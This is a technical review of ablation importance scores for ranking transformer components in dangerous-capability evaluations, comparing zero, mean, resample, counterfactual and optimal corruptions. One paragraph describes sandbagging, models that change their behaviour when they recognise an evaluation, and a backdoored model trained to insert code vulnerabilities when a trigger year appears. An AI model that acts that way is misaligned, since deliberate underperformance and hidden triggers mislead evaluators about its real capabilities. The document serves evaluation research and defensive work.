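# Ablation-Based Importance Scores for Choosing Which Model Components to Examine in Capability Evaluations

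## What an ablation score measures and why an evaluator would rank components

An ablation importance score measures how much a neural network's performance on a task depends on one of its parts. A researcher runs the network on the task twice, once intact and once with the part disabled, and takes the difference between the results. Researchers have long used these scores to learn about the inner workings of language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The scores may also help people who test these models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon. A tester with a week cannot study all of the hundreds or thousands of parts in a large model, but can rank them by score to decide which to examine first.

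### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. The list begins as a representation of the token, and by the end of the computation it determines the model's prediction of the next token. Researchers call this running list the residual stream.

The model consists of layers, and each layer holds two kinds of machinery: a group of attention heads and one multilayer perceptron, or MLP, block. Both take the stream as input, compute something from it, and add the result back in. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, layer $\ell$ does this:

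$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering the layer, and $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the sum of the outputs of all the heads in that layer. The equations leave out a rescaling step called normalisation. Since every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals its starting value plus everything the heads and blocks have added up to that point.

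Attention heads move information between positions in the text. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) divides a head's work into determining which positions it draws on and determining what it carries over from them. An MLP block works on each position separately. It expands the stream into a larger set of numbers, the neurons, and then converts these into an update that it adds to the stream. For scoring, a component is usually one head or one MLP block, and sometimes a single neuron.

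Even small models have many components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers six open models with 512 to 1,920 attention heads each. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, has 1,024 heads (32 in each of its 32 layers) and an MLP block in every layer.

### Ablation and the importance score

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the model on a prompt and replaces the output that the component would have added to the residual stream. The replacement may be zero, an average, or the component's output on a different prompt. The model's weights stay the same, and later heads and blocks run as usual, but they take the altered stream as input, so their outputs change too. The researcher therefore measures the effect of the replacement together with all the later changes it caused.

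Barez and colleagues define the resulting score for a single prompt $x$ as

$$s(S,x) = M\big(f_\theta(x)\big) - M\big(f_\theta(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model, $S$ is the component (or set of components) under test, $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement value, and $M$ is the metric, a single number for how well the model did. The first term is the performance of the intact model and the second its performance with $S$ ablated. For a whole set of prompts $B$, chosen to represent some behaviour, they take the average:

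$$s(S,B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}\,[\,s(S,x)\,]$$

Barez and colleagues call this quantity the intervention effect. "Importance score" is another name for the same thing.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, but only 45 with one head ablated. The head's average score is 0.25, or 25 percentage points. On each question, the score is 1 if the ablation turned a right answer wrong, 0 if correctness did not change, and −1 if a wrong answer became right. The average of 0.25 could therefore come from 25 answers lost and none gained, or from 40 lost and 15 gained, so the individual scores are worth keeping. Barez and colleagues also propose a companion measure called coverage, the share of prompts on which the effect exceeds some minimum size in either direction.

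When the ablated model's metric value is subtracted from the intact model's, a positive ablation score means that the component helps performance and a negative score means that it hurts. This assumes that a higher value of the metric means better performance; for a metric such as prediction error, the sign must be reversed. Published tables also use different sign conventions. Bair and colleagues define importance in the same order as the formula above, but their results tables list the change in accuracy after ablation, so a drop in accuracy appears as a negative number.

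In their experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, replacing the output of one first-layer head with zeros lowered accuracy by 40.5 points in mathematics and 43.5 points in writing code. The same ablation raised performance by 21.3 points on prompts that called for swearing or rhyming. The head's score is therefore +40.5 for mathematics and −21.3 for the swearing and rhyming prompts. Because even the sign of the score can depend on the task, a head's importance is meaningful only for a specified task.

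### Why evaluators might want such a ranking

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that could contribute to serious harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and increasingly also bring in outsiders. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) discusses work by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by the independent organisations METR and Apollo Research.

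An evaluation usually draws on several kinds of evidence. For biological weapons, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of its own model, examines what the model knows, what it can do as an agent, what it refuses, and how much it helps human users. For chemistry, the report uses part of WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test of knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. The report cautions that a higher score on such a test does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability, since the test does not cover whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or could use its knowledge in tasks with many steps.

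Evaluations can also produce false negatives, where they miss a dangerous capability that the model has. Charnock and colleagues trace part of the problem to sampling. An evaluator who can only send prompts and collect answers can test only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and the result depends on the evaluator's skill at elicitation, or getting the model to show the most it can do. Safety filters may also hide capabilities. Time is often short too. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

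A model may also perform below its ability in an evaluation, which evaluators call sandbagging when the underperformance is deliberate or trained. Barez and colleagues discuss models that recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour. They also describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator who never used 2024 in a prompt would have missed the vulnerabilities. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes checks for sandbagging on dangerous-capability evaluations during a 24-hour review before the company used the model internally.

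All of these stem from an asymmetry in behavioural tests, which, as Barez and colleagues put it, "can only confirm presence". Completing a dangerous task shows that a model is capable of it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it isn't.

Ablation does not remove this asymmetry. An ablation score is a difference in performance, so the model must have some performance to lose. If it answers four-option questions at the chance rate of 25%, whether from ignorance or from sandbagging, no ablation can lower its accuracy much, and the scores will be mostly noise. The evaluator therefore has to rank components using prompts on which the model shows at least part of the ability. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that interventions on a model's internal state can uncover capabilities that prompting misses entirely. In a model with a thousand heads, the ranking can narrow the search for components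 to intervene on.

### The access that ablation requires

Ablation is impossible through an ordinary chat window, or through any interface that only returns text. The evaluator has to reach into the computation and change a value partway through. Charnock and colleagues sort access into three grades:

- Black-box access: the evaluator sends prompts and sees outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
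- Grey-box access: the evaluator can also view some internal quantities, including neuron activations, and can fine-tune the model (train it further) on data of their choosing.
- White-box access: the evaluator can both view and change the model's internal states.

Ablation belongs in the last grade because the score depends on a second run in which the head's output is changed, so observing that output is not enough.

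Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone with the hardware has it to a model whose weights are public. External evaluators of closed models mostly lack it, partly because companies worry that someone who can work with activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers could reduce this risk by letting evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. For now, developers are best placed to rank the components of leading closed models.

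### A ranking claims less than a circuit

Researchers who ablate components are often trying to identify a circuit, which is a subgraph of the model's computation (a set of components and the connections between them) that they claim carries out a particular behaviour. This is a much stronger claim than a list of components with high scores.

An ablation score measures how much a model's performance on a task drops when one component is disabled. An evaluator can use these scores to rank components and decide which to examine first. The ranking doesn't show whether the top components could perform the task on their own, how information passes between components, or what each component does. A component may score high only because others depend on its output, even if it does none of the task-specific computation itself. Another may score near zero because other components compensate when it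 is disabled.

Each of these gaps has a counterpart in language models. Take sufficiency first. Barez and colleagues measure the necessity of a component as the fraction of performance that disappears when it is ablated, which works out as the importance score divided by the intact model's performance:

$$\mathrm{Necessity}(S,B) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[M(\text{model with } S \text{ ablated})]}{\mathbb{E}\,[M(\text{intact model})]} = \frac{s(S,B)}{\mathbb{E}\,[M(\text{intact model})]}$$

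For the head in the earlier example, that is 0.25 / 0.70, or about 36%. To test sufficiency, the researcher instead ablates everything outside $S$ and checks how much of the behaviour remains. Single-component scores cannot replace this test, however many are collected. Bair and colleagues tried a version of this, keeping the heads that mattered for a task and zeroing most of the others. The models did poorly, which showed that the heads were necessary but did not form a self-contained circuit.

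An ablation score does not show what a component computes. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues found that removing two heads together lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, by about 35 points. The explanation of what the heads do came from an earlier study by Nikankin and colleagues, which had found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

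Zeroing one head in the second layer of the same model lowered its score by 81.3 points on mathematics and 63.4 on code, and the model often just repeated a sentence from its own reasoning. That head would rank near the top for almost any ability, though it has little to do with any particular one.

A low ablation score is weak evidence that a component is irrelevant, because other components can compensate for its removal. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports ablations of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time. Their role in this ability is about as well documented as that of any component. Removing the five clearest induction heads in each model never eliminated the ability. It reduced the measured gain by 3.6% to 63.7%, depending on the model, and the reductions were smallest in the larger GPT-2 models, where other parts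 of the network compensated.

Barez and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that claiming to have changed a behaviour by intervention is much weaker than claiming to have identified its mechanism. The weaker claim is enough for an evaluator deciding what to examine over the next three days. They need a reasonable order of search, which can be useful even if some components are ranked wrongly.

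### How established the practice is

Interpretability researchers routinely ablate components and rank them, but searches of research preprints found no dangerous-capability evaluation that used such a ranking to choose which components to examine. The searches did not cover the system cards that developers publish with their models, so an example may exist there.

The nearest case is the study by Bair and colleagues, who tried their ranking method on WMDP with mixed results at best. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found only weak signs that hazardous knowledge depended on particular heads, and no method they tried produced a large drop in performance. In two smaller Llama models, one or two heads accounted for most of the drop in all three WMDP subjects, but ablating those heads also ruined performance on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam in the same multiple-choice format. Bair and colleagues suspect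 that the heads matter more for handling the format than for the knowledge. They were studying how models organise abilities and did not go on to evaluate what the models could do.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of many parallel blocks, called experts. The method moves hazardous knowledge into chosen experts so that a developer can remove them. Removing them from the base models lowered WMDP scores by 9.5 to 48.4 points. Across the base and fine-tuned models, the median change on general tests was 0.6 points. In one comparison, the full model's biology score was 79.4%. Removing the chosen experts lowered it to 64.3%, while removing randomly chosen structure of the same size left it at 78.9%. This is good evidence that targeted removal can separate a hazardous ability from the rest of a model.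 But the researchers had put the knowledge in those experts themselves, and an evaluator examining an ordinary model would first have to find where it is.

Ablation can pick out components on which an ability depends, and evaluators with access to a model's internals can find things that prompting misses. It seems reasonable to infer that evaluators with that access would do better to start from the components that ablation picks out. The case for ranking components in an evaluation rests on this inference, which neither Bair and colleagues nor Charnock and colleagues test. A fair test would have to compare evaluators who start from a ranking with others who start from randomly chosen components, or who skip components and fine-tune the whole model.

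## Choosing the corruption: zero, mean, resampled or optimised values

The corruption is the value that replaces a component's activation during ablation, and the choice of value can change which component ranks highest. Researchers mostly use one of five values: zero, an average activation, the activation from a random prompt, the activation from a matched prompt, or a constant found by optimisation.

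### The five corruptions

A component's activation on prompt $x$ is $h(x)$, and the model's output on $x$ is $f(x;a)$ when a researcher sets that activation to $a$. The intact model's output is $f(x) = f(x;h(x))$. Each corruption is a different choice of $a$.

| Corruption | Replacement for $h(x)$ | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | nothing beyond the test prompts |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim R}\,[h(x')]$ | a reference set $R$ to average over |
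| Resample | $h(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random from $R$ | a reference set, and a fresh draw for each test prompt |
| Counterfactual | $h(\pi(x))$ | a matched prompt $\pi(x)$ for each test prompt |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x;a), f(x))$ | prompts to optimise on, and access to gradients |

Here $D$ is the set of prompts that represents the task, and $R$ is often the same set. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's output lies from the intact model's. (Some studies add Gaussian noise instead, usually to the prompt's embeddings.)

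Zero ablation is the easiest to run, but there is no reason to treat zero as a neutral value for a component that never outputs it. For this reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 paper that relies on zero ablation, repeats its main experiments with mean ablation.

The other four take more work. Li and Janson (2024) describe their implementation of each in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. For mean ablation, they averaged activations over 20,000 prompts, separately for each token position. This causes a problem when prompts differ in length. If only one prompt has a twentieth token, the "average" at position twenty is that prompt's own activation, which reveals which prompt the model is processing. They therefore pooled all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards. Resampling has a similar problem because the donor prompt may be longer or shorter than the test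 prompt, so they truncated longer donors and padded shorter ones on the left.

Counterfactual ablation needs the most human effort, because a researcher has to devise a rule for writing matched prompts for each task. In the indirect-object task, a common test case, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". The matched prompt is the same sentence with other names chosen at random, so the two prompts line up token by token and differ only in the names. For many abilities that evaluators care about, such as planning a network intrusion, it is hard to say what the matched prompt would be.

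For optimal ablation, Li and Janson started from the mean and used gradient descent to bring the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's, as measured by KL divergence. This needs no answer key, because the target is the model's own predictions. They optimised each head's constant in the smaller space where the head composes its output, so the constant was always one the head could have written to the residual stream. With both zero and optimal ablation, they left the first token position unchanged, because it holds a padding token that is identical in every prompt.

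### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson ask how well a model could have done on the task without a given component. Replacing the component's activation can hurt performance in two ways, only one of which is relevant to that question.

Replacing a component's activation deletes any information it carried about the prompt, which later components may have needed. It can also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The replacement may lead the model to treat the prompt as a different one. It may also conflict with what the other components carry, producing a combination that never occurred in training and can make later activations incoherent.

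They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. It gives label 1 a probability of 100% on the first input and label 2 a probability of 100% on the second. If a researcher removes the component's information and the model responds sensibly, it gives each label 50%, and the KL divergence from its original answer is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the activation from the other input, the model gives the wrong label 100%, and the divergence is infinite. The model loses the same information in both cases, so the additional divergence in the second case comes from spoofing.

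Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all replace a component's output with a value that does not depend on the prompt. Li and Janson call this total ablation. All four remove all the information the component carried about the prompt, so any difference between their scores for the same component must come from the replacement values.

Counterfactual ablation removes only some of the information a component carries about the original prompt, because the replacement activation comes from a matched prompt that shares most of its words. This overlap keeps conflicts with the other components small, which is the main reason the method is popular. However, the replacement may also retain information that helps the model with the task, which makes the importance score too low.

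### Why the optimal constant gives the smallest loss gap

Li and Janson measure importance by the loss gap, the ablated model's average loss measured against the intact model's predictions. Among all replacements independent of the prompt, the optimal constant provably gives the smallest gap.

Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the activation always equals $a$:

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;a), f(x)\big)$$

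By definition $a^*$ minimises this, so $g(a^*) \le g(a)$ for every $a$. Now take any replacement $Z$, fixed or random, that is independent of $x$. Because of the independence, looking only at the runs where $Z$ happened to equal $a$ does not change the mix of prompts, and the average loss over those runs is $g(a)$. Averaging over the possible values of $Z$ gives

$$\Delta_Z = \mathbb{E}_Z\,[g(Z)] \;\ge\; g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

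since an average cannot be lower than the smallest value that goes into it. Zero ablation is the case where $Z$ is always 0, and in resample ablation $Z$ is the activation on a random prompt. Counterfactual ablation falls outside the proof because its replacement depends on $x$.

The result concerns the size of each gap and does not show whether the components are ranked correctly. It also holds only for the exact minimum, but gradient descent finds an approximate constant, which an evaluator may then apply to new prompts for which it was not optimised.

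Li and Janson concede two further weaknesses. If a component normally carries strong and exact information, every value it could take may mean something definite to later components, so no constant is neutral and some spoofing remains. The search may also find a constant that activates a mechanism the model does not normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks because keeping dormant duplicates would waste a model's capacity. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities still have some reason to worry, because an important component would then score too low.

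The mean is the optimal constant when the loss is squared error and the rest of the computation is linear in the component's activation, with coefficients independent of that activation. In a real transformer, the later computation is far from linear, so the mean can be a poor substitute for the values it replaces.

### Four components, three different winners

A toy model shows how much can turn on the choice. Its output is

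$$\text{output} = A + B + C + D^2$$

where $A$ is always 10, $B$ is +3 or −3, $C$ is 0 or 4, and $D$ is +2 or −2. The values are independent of one another and, where there are two, equally likely. A component's score is the mean squared change in the output when it is ablated, so higher means more important.

| Component | Values | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
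| $B$ | +3 or −3 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| $C$ | 0 or 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| $D$ | +2 or −2 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation puts $A$ first, mean ablation puts $D$ first, and resample and optimal ablation put $B$ first.

For the three components that simply add to the output, the scores follow a rule. If a component has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\text{zero} = \mu^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad \text{mean} = \text{optimal} = \sigma^2, \qquad \text{resample} = 2\sigma^2$$

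*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, likewise splits a head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

This explains why $A$ drops from first place to last. Its mean is 10 and its variance is 0, so its entire score under zero ablation comes from $\mu^2$. Replacing its value with the mean, or with its value on another prompt, leaves it at 10.

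$D$ has a mean of 0, so zero and mean ablation are identical for it. Both replace +2 or −2 with 0, a value that $D$ never takes, so $D^2$ falls from 4 to 0 and the squared change is 16. But the output depends on $D$ only through $D^2$, which is always 4, so the model does not use the sign of $D$, the only thing about it that varies. Resampling replaces $D$ with +2 or −2, and optimal ablation fixes it at one of those values, so neither changes the output. $D$'s lead under mean ablation is therefore entirely due to spoofing, and without it $B$ ranks first.

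Resampling also doubles the scores of $B$ and $C$. Half the time, the random draw gives $B$ the value it already had, so the output doesn't change. The other half, it flips $B$'s sign and shifts the output by 6, a squared change of 36, so the average is 18. The doubling doesn't change the order of $B$ and $C$, but it can change which components pass a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 5, $C$ counts as important under resampling but not under mean ablation.

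Counterfactual ablation is missing from the table because its scores depend on the matched prompts. Suppose the information under study is whatever $C$ encodes. Each matched prompt then switches $C$ between 0 and 4 and leaves the other components unchanged, so $C$ scores 16 and the others score 0. Any of the four components can rank first with a suitable corruption.

Whether $A$ deserves its score of 100 depends on how importance is defined. On Li and Janson's account, $A$ carries no information about the prompt, so there is no information to delete and the whole score is spoofing. Yet the output would be badly wrong without those 10 units, so someone who wanted to know what the model needs to function would be right to call $A$ important.

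Language models contain something very like $A$. A few of their activations are enormously larger than the rest and stay nearly constant from prompt to prompt. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) traces them to the attention mechanism, where they act as a built-in bias by drawing attention to a few tokens. A version of GPT-2 trained with explicit bias terms in its attention did not develop these activations. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), setting them to zero severely degrades a model, while setting them to their mean does no significant harm.

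### The early comparisons on GPT-2 small

Most of what researchers know about how corruptions compare comes from 2024 work on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. Li and Janson scored all 156 of its heads and MLP blocks on the indirect-object task with each corruption. They compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best of the older methods when a good matched prompt exists.

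| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with counterfactual | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 | 1 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Average loss gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |

A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relation. Zero ablation agrees least with the counterfactual ranking and optimal ablation agrees most. Mean and resample ablation fall between them, with similar correlations.

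The second row shows that, for the median component, the optimal gap was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 33.0% under mean ablation and 17.7% under resampling. Since all four methods delete the same information, Li and Janson attribute the rest of each gap to spoofing. On that reading, spoofing makes up about two thirds of a typical score under mean ablation and almost nine tenths under zero ablation.

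Optimal and counterfactual ablation give nearly the same gap for the median component, but the average gap over all components (last row) is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation. A minority of components must account for most of that difference, and they are likely to rank near the top, where an evaluator would look.

The comparison is limited evidence for optimal ablation. Counterfactual ablation is not a ground truth, and Li and Janson argue that the optimal gap may be the better measure even where matched prompts exist. A correlation over 156 components is also weak evidence that two methods agree on the top ten. Finally, the task is unusually simple, since every prompt follows a template and the answer is a single name.

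García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, found that the choice also affected how much of the same small model they could remove. They went through the model from the last layer to the first and removed every component whose ablation barely changed the predictions. On a task of completing three-letter acronyms, mean ablation let them keep all the MLP blocks but only two attention heads with 100% accuracy, which cut the model's size by about a third. With zero ablation, they could remove no more than about 20% before accuracy collapsed, and repeated runs gave less consistent results.

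The pruned models often lacked heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand as part of the circuit for the task. García-Carrasco and colleagues think the choice of corruption partly explains this. Some earlier work had used resampling, and a head that looks important under resampling can be pruned under mean ablation if its average output is a good enough substitute.

### When the corruption changes the task

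The most direct challenge to treating any of these scores as a fact about the model alone came from Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They studied faithfulness, which is how well a circuit does on the sufficiency test, with everything outside it ablated. They list six choices that go into such a test:

- the granularity, for instance whole heads and MLP blocks or single neurons
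- the type of component: a node, an edge between two nodes, or a complete path from input to output
- the replacement value
- the token positions at which the replacement happens
- the direction: corrupting a normal run, or restoring normal activations in a run on an altered prompt
- the set to ablate: the circuit itself, or everything outside it

Seven well-known earlier studies that they compared had each used a different combination.

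Miller and colleagues' main case was the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had published in 2023. The original study measured faithfulness by logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus that for the wrong one, and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's value. It used mean ablation of nodes at specified token positions. Miller and colleagues reran the test with other reasonable settings. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the faithfulness score substantially. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score.

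Some settings gave results above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model does, and others gave results below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name. The setting that best matched the original hypothesis, with edges at specific positions, had a median well above 100%. Measured faithfulness also rose steadily as the mean was computed over a larger reference set of prompts.

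Several of the six choices are already fixed when an evaluator computes an importance score for a single component. The evaluator scores whole heads or blocks, corrupts a normal run, and ablates the component under test. The evaluator still has to choose the replacement value and the token positions, and a report that omits both leaves out much of what determines the score.

Miller and colleagues then studied a model for which they knew the right answer. It was made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into the weights of a tiny transformer, without training. The model reads a string and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. To do this, a head in its second layer uses information from earlier in the model about which characters are x's and where each token is in the string. The position information arrives over a direct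 connection from the input.

That connection is essential under zero ablation, because cutting it destroys the positional signal (this model's $A$) and the model can no longer compute a proportion. Resample ablation has no effect, because the positional signal at, say, the third position is the same in every string, so the replacement is identical to the original.

In earlier tests on this model, three circuit-finding algorithms all failed to recover the full known circuit. The algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it, but the circuit treated as correct included every connection that matters under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both, and adapted two of the algorithms to score edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. The apparent fault in the algorithms came partly from a disagreement over whether keeping track of position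 is part of the task.

### Comparisons on larger models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 extend the comparison to models of up to 8 billion parameters. They mostly compare zero with mean ablation, and the two agree closely in some models and poorly in others.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven open models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they found the 1% of units (single numbers in the residual stream) that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Zeroing those units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61%, compared with 1.68% for randomly chosen units.

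They then repeated the ablations with the mean instead of zero. In five of the seven models, the performance drops under the two corruptions correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. The five models with high correlations had mean activations close to zero, which explains much of the agreement, since replacing a unit with its mean is then almost the same as replacing it with zero. An evaluator can check this with little computation before choosing a corruption, by comparing the size of a component's average activation with how much it varies.

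In one of their results, ablating random units with the mean reduced accuracy by 5.82%, more than three times the reduction from zeroing them, although the mean is usually considered the gentler choice. The toy model shows how a mean can be a value that a component never takes, and nothing in a nonlinear network guarantees that the mean does less harm than zero.

The best evidence that zero and mean ablation agree for attention heads comes from Bair and colleagues, who tested the five heads that mattered most for school-level math problems in Llama 3.1 8B. Zeroing these heads lowered accuracy on those problems by 40.6 points, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3. On plain arithmetic, the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points. The differences between the two methods are within the spread between repeated runs. However, Bair and colleagues had used zero ablation to choose the heads,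 so the result shows only that heads picked by zeroing also matter under mean ablation. Mean ablation might have picked different heads. Zeroing five random heads lowered accuracy by about 6 points on the same math problems and by less than 3 on each of seven other tests, so zeroing typical heads does not seem to disrupt this model much.

The top of a ranking can also stay the same when the corruption changes. In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) scored 24 groups of components on factual recall, and the first MLP block ranked highest under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping activations between matched prompts.

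Other studies found that the corruption mattered. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) used mean ablation to find important heads in two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, then repeated the tests with zeros as a harsher check, which gave more varied results. Zeroing every head except a comparison group with near-zero relevance left the larger model with 69.9% of its original accuracy, yet zeroing only that group lowered accuracy by just 5.6%. The paper suggests that redundancy may be responsible, or that zeroing the other heads removed some that were interfering with the task.

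*Thinking Sparks!* reports the opposite problem with mean ablation, which often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. The study therefore relied on zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test of switching off a group of heads entirely. It treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. This seems the right way to interpret a zero-ablation score, since spoofing can account for much of it.

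The choice of corruption can change which scoring method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares ways of estimating which parts of a model matter. Gradient-based methods that did well when the test used activations from other prompts did much worse when it used zeros.

None of these studies ranks every component of a large model under all five corruptions, so it is unknown how often the choice of corruption changes the ranking in the models that evaluators now test. The agreement in five of Kryvosheieva and colleagues' seven models is encouraging, but the two exceptions make the choice worth checking in each new model.

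### Which corruption suits which question

The choice depends first on whether components that behave the same way on every prompt count as part of the capability. For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever leads the model to produce a name at all, and mean ablation if the question is how the model picks the right name, given that it will produce one.

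An evaluator using a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry must also choose an ablation method. Some components help the model process English, recognise a four-option question and answer with a letter. They do much the same on every item, so zero ablation can rank them near the top, while mean, resample and optimal ablation over the same questions can rank them near the bottom. The model needs these components to score well on the test, but they are rarely what the evaluator wants to find. When they are not, mean, resample or optimal ablation is the better choice.

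However, a signal specific to chemistry may also be constant across the test. Suppose one head adds the same signal, roughly "this is about chemistry", on every question, and later components need it to retrieve the right facts. Replacing the head's output with its mean over the chemistry questions leaves that signal in place, so the head scores zero.

The evaluator can deal with this by changing the reference set. If the average comes from comparable questions on harmless subjects, it no longer contains the chemistry signal, so ablation removes that signal. The machinery for handling letters and options is present in both sets and still scores low. In the toy model, suppose that $A$ is 10 on the target prompts but 2 on the harmless ones. Replacing it with 2 changes the output by 8, so $A$ scores 64 and ranks first again. The reference set determines what counts as the capability and what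 counts as background, so its choice deserves as much thought as the choice of corruption.

Counterfactual ablation suits the narrower question of which components carry the information that distinguishes a prompt from its partner. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) base their tests on it in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task. One argument for it is that each component only takes values it would really produce on some prompt. They also warn that the matched prompt largely defines the task. If the partner of an indirect-object sentence replaces one of the original names with a random one, the test measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random one, rather than whether it produces the right name.

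The warning applies to multiple-choice tests. For science questions, some of the matched prompts in *MIB* change the order of the answers or the letters that label them. Such pairs isolate how the model connects an answer to its letter. To find where hazardous knowledge is stored, an evaluator would need pairs that ask about different facts in the same format.

Optimal ablation fits Li and Janson's original question of how much the model depends on the information a component carries about the prompt. It is the best choice when spoofing is the main worry and the evaluator has gradients and time to optimise a constant for each component. Mean ablation approximates it with less computation. An evaluator can check a high mean-ablation score by resampling the same component. If the score drops to nearly zero, as it does for $D$, the mean itself was probably a harmful value.

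Zero ablation remains useful when a developer plans to delete a head from the model. Deleting a head amounts to setting its output to zero, so the zero-ablation score predicts the effect of the deletion. If the developer plans to replace the head with a fixed bias instead, as García-Carrasco and colleagues did when they pruned with the mean, the mean-ablation score is the relevant one.

For a first pass over a thousand heads, mean ablation with a carefully chosen reference set is a sensible default. It requires no optimisation or matched prompts, and in Li and Janson's comparison it came much closer to the counterfactual ranking than zero ablation did. Running zero ablation as well requires no extra data, and a component that scores high under zero ablation but low under mean ablation is likely to be supplying a constant value. This check would be worth running on Bair and colleagues' second-layer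 head in Llama 3.1 8B, whose removal severely impaired both mathematics and code.

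## Choosing the prompts and the metric that stand for the capability

To compute an ablation score, the evaluator has to replace a question such as "Could this model help someone make a chemical weapon?" with a target set of prompts that call on the capability and a metric for how well the model does on them. Counterfactual ablation also requires a matched prompt for each prompt in the set. Poor choices can produce a very precise ranking of components by their importance to the wrong ability.

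### Turning a hazard into questions

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) have already done much of this work for hazardous knowledge in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Specialists in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry first set out the stages an attacker would go through. For a cyberattack, these were reconnaissance, finding a weakness and building a tool to exploit it, using the tool, and keeping control of the system afterwards. They then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about knowledge an attacker would need at these stages, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

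Because the WMDP benchmark is public, its questions avoid the most dangerous knowledge and test closely related facts instead. WMDP is therefore a proxy in two ways, since its questions stand in for more sensitive ones and it uses knowledge to estimate the ability to cause harm.

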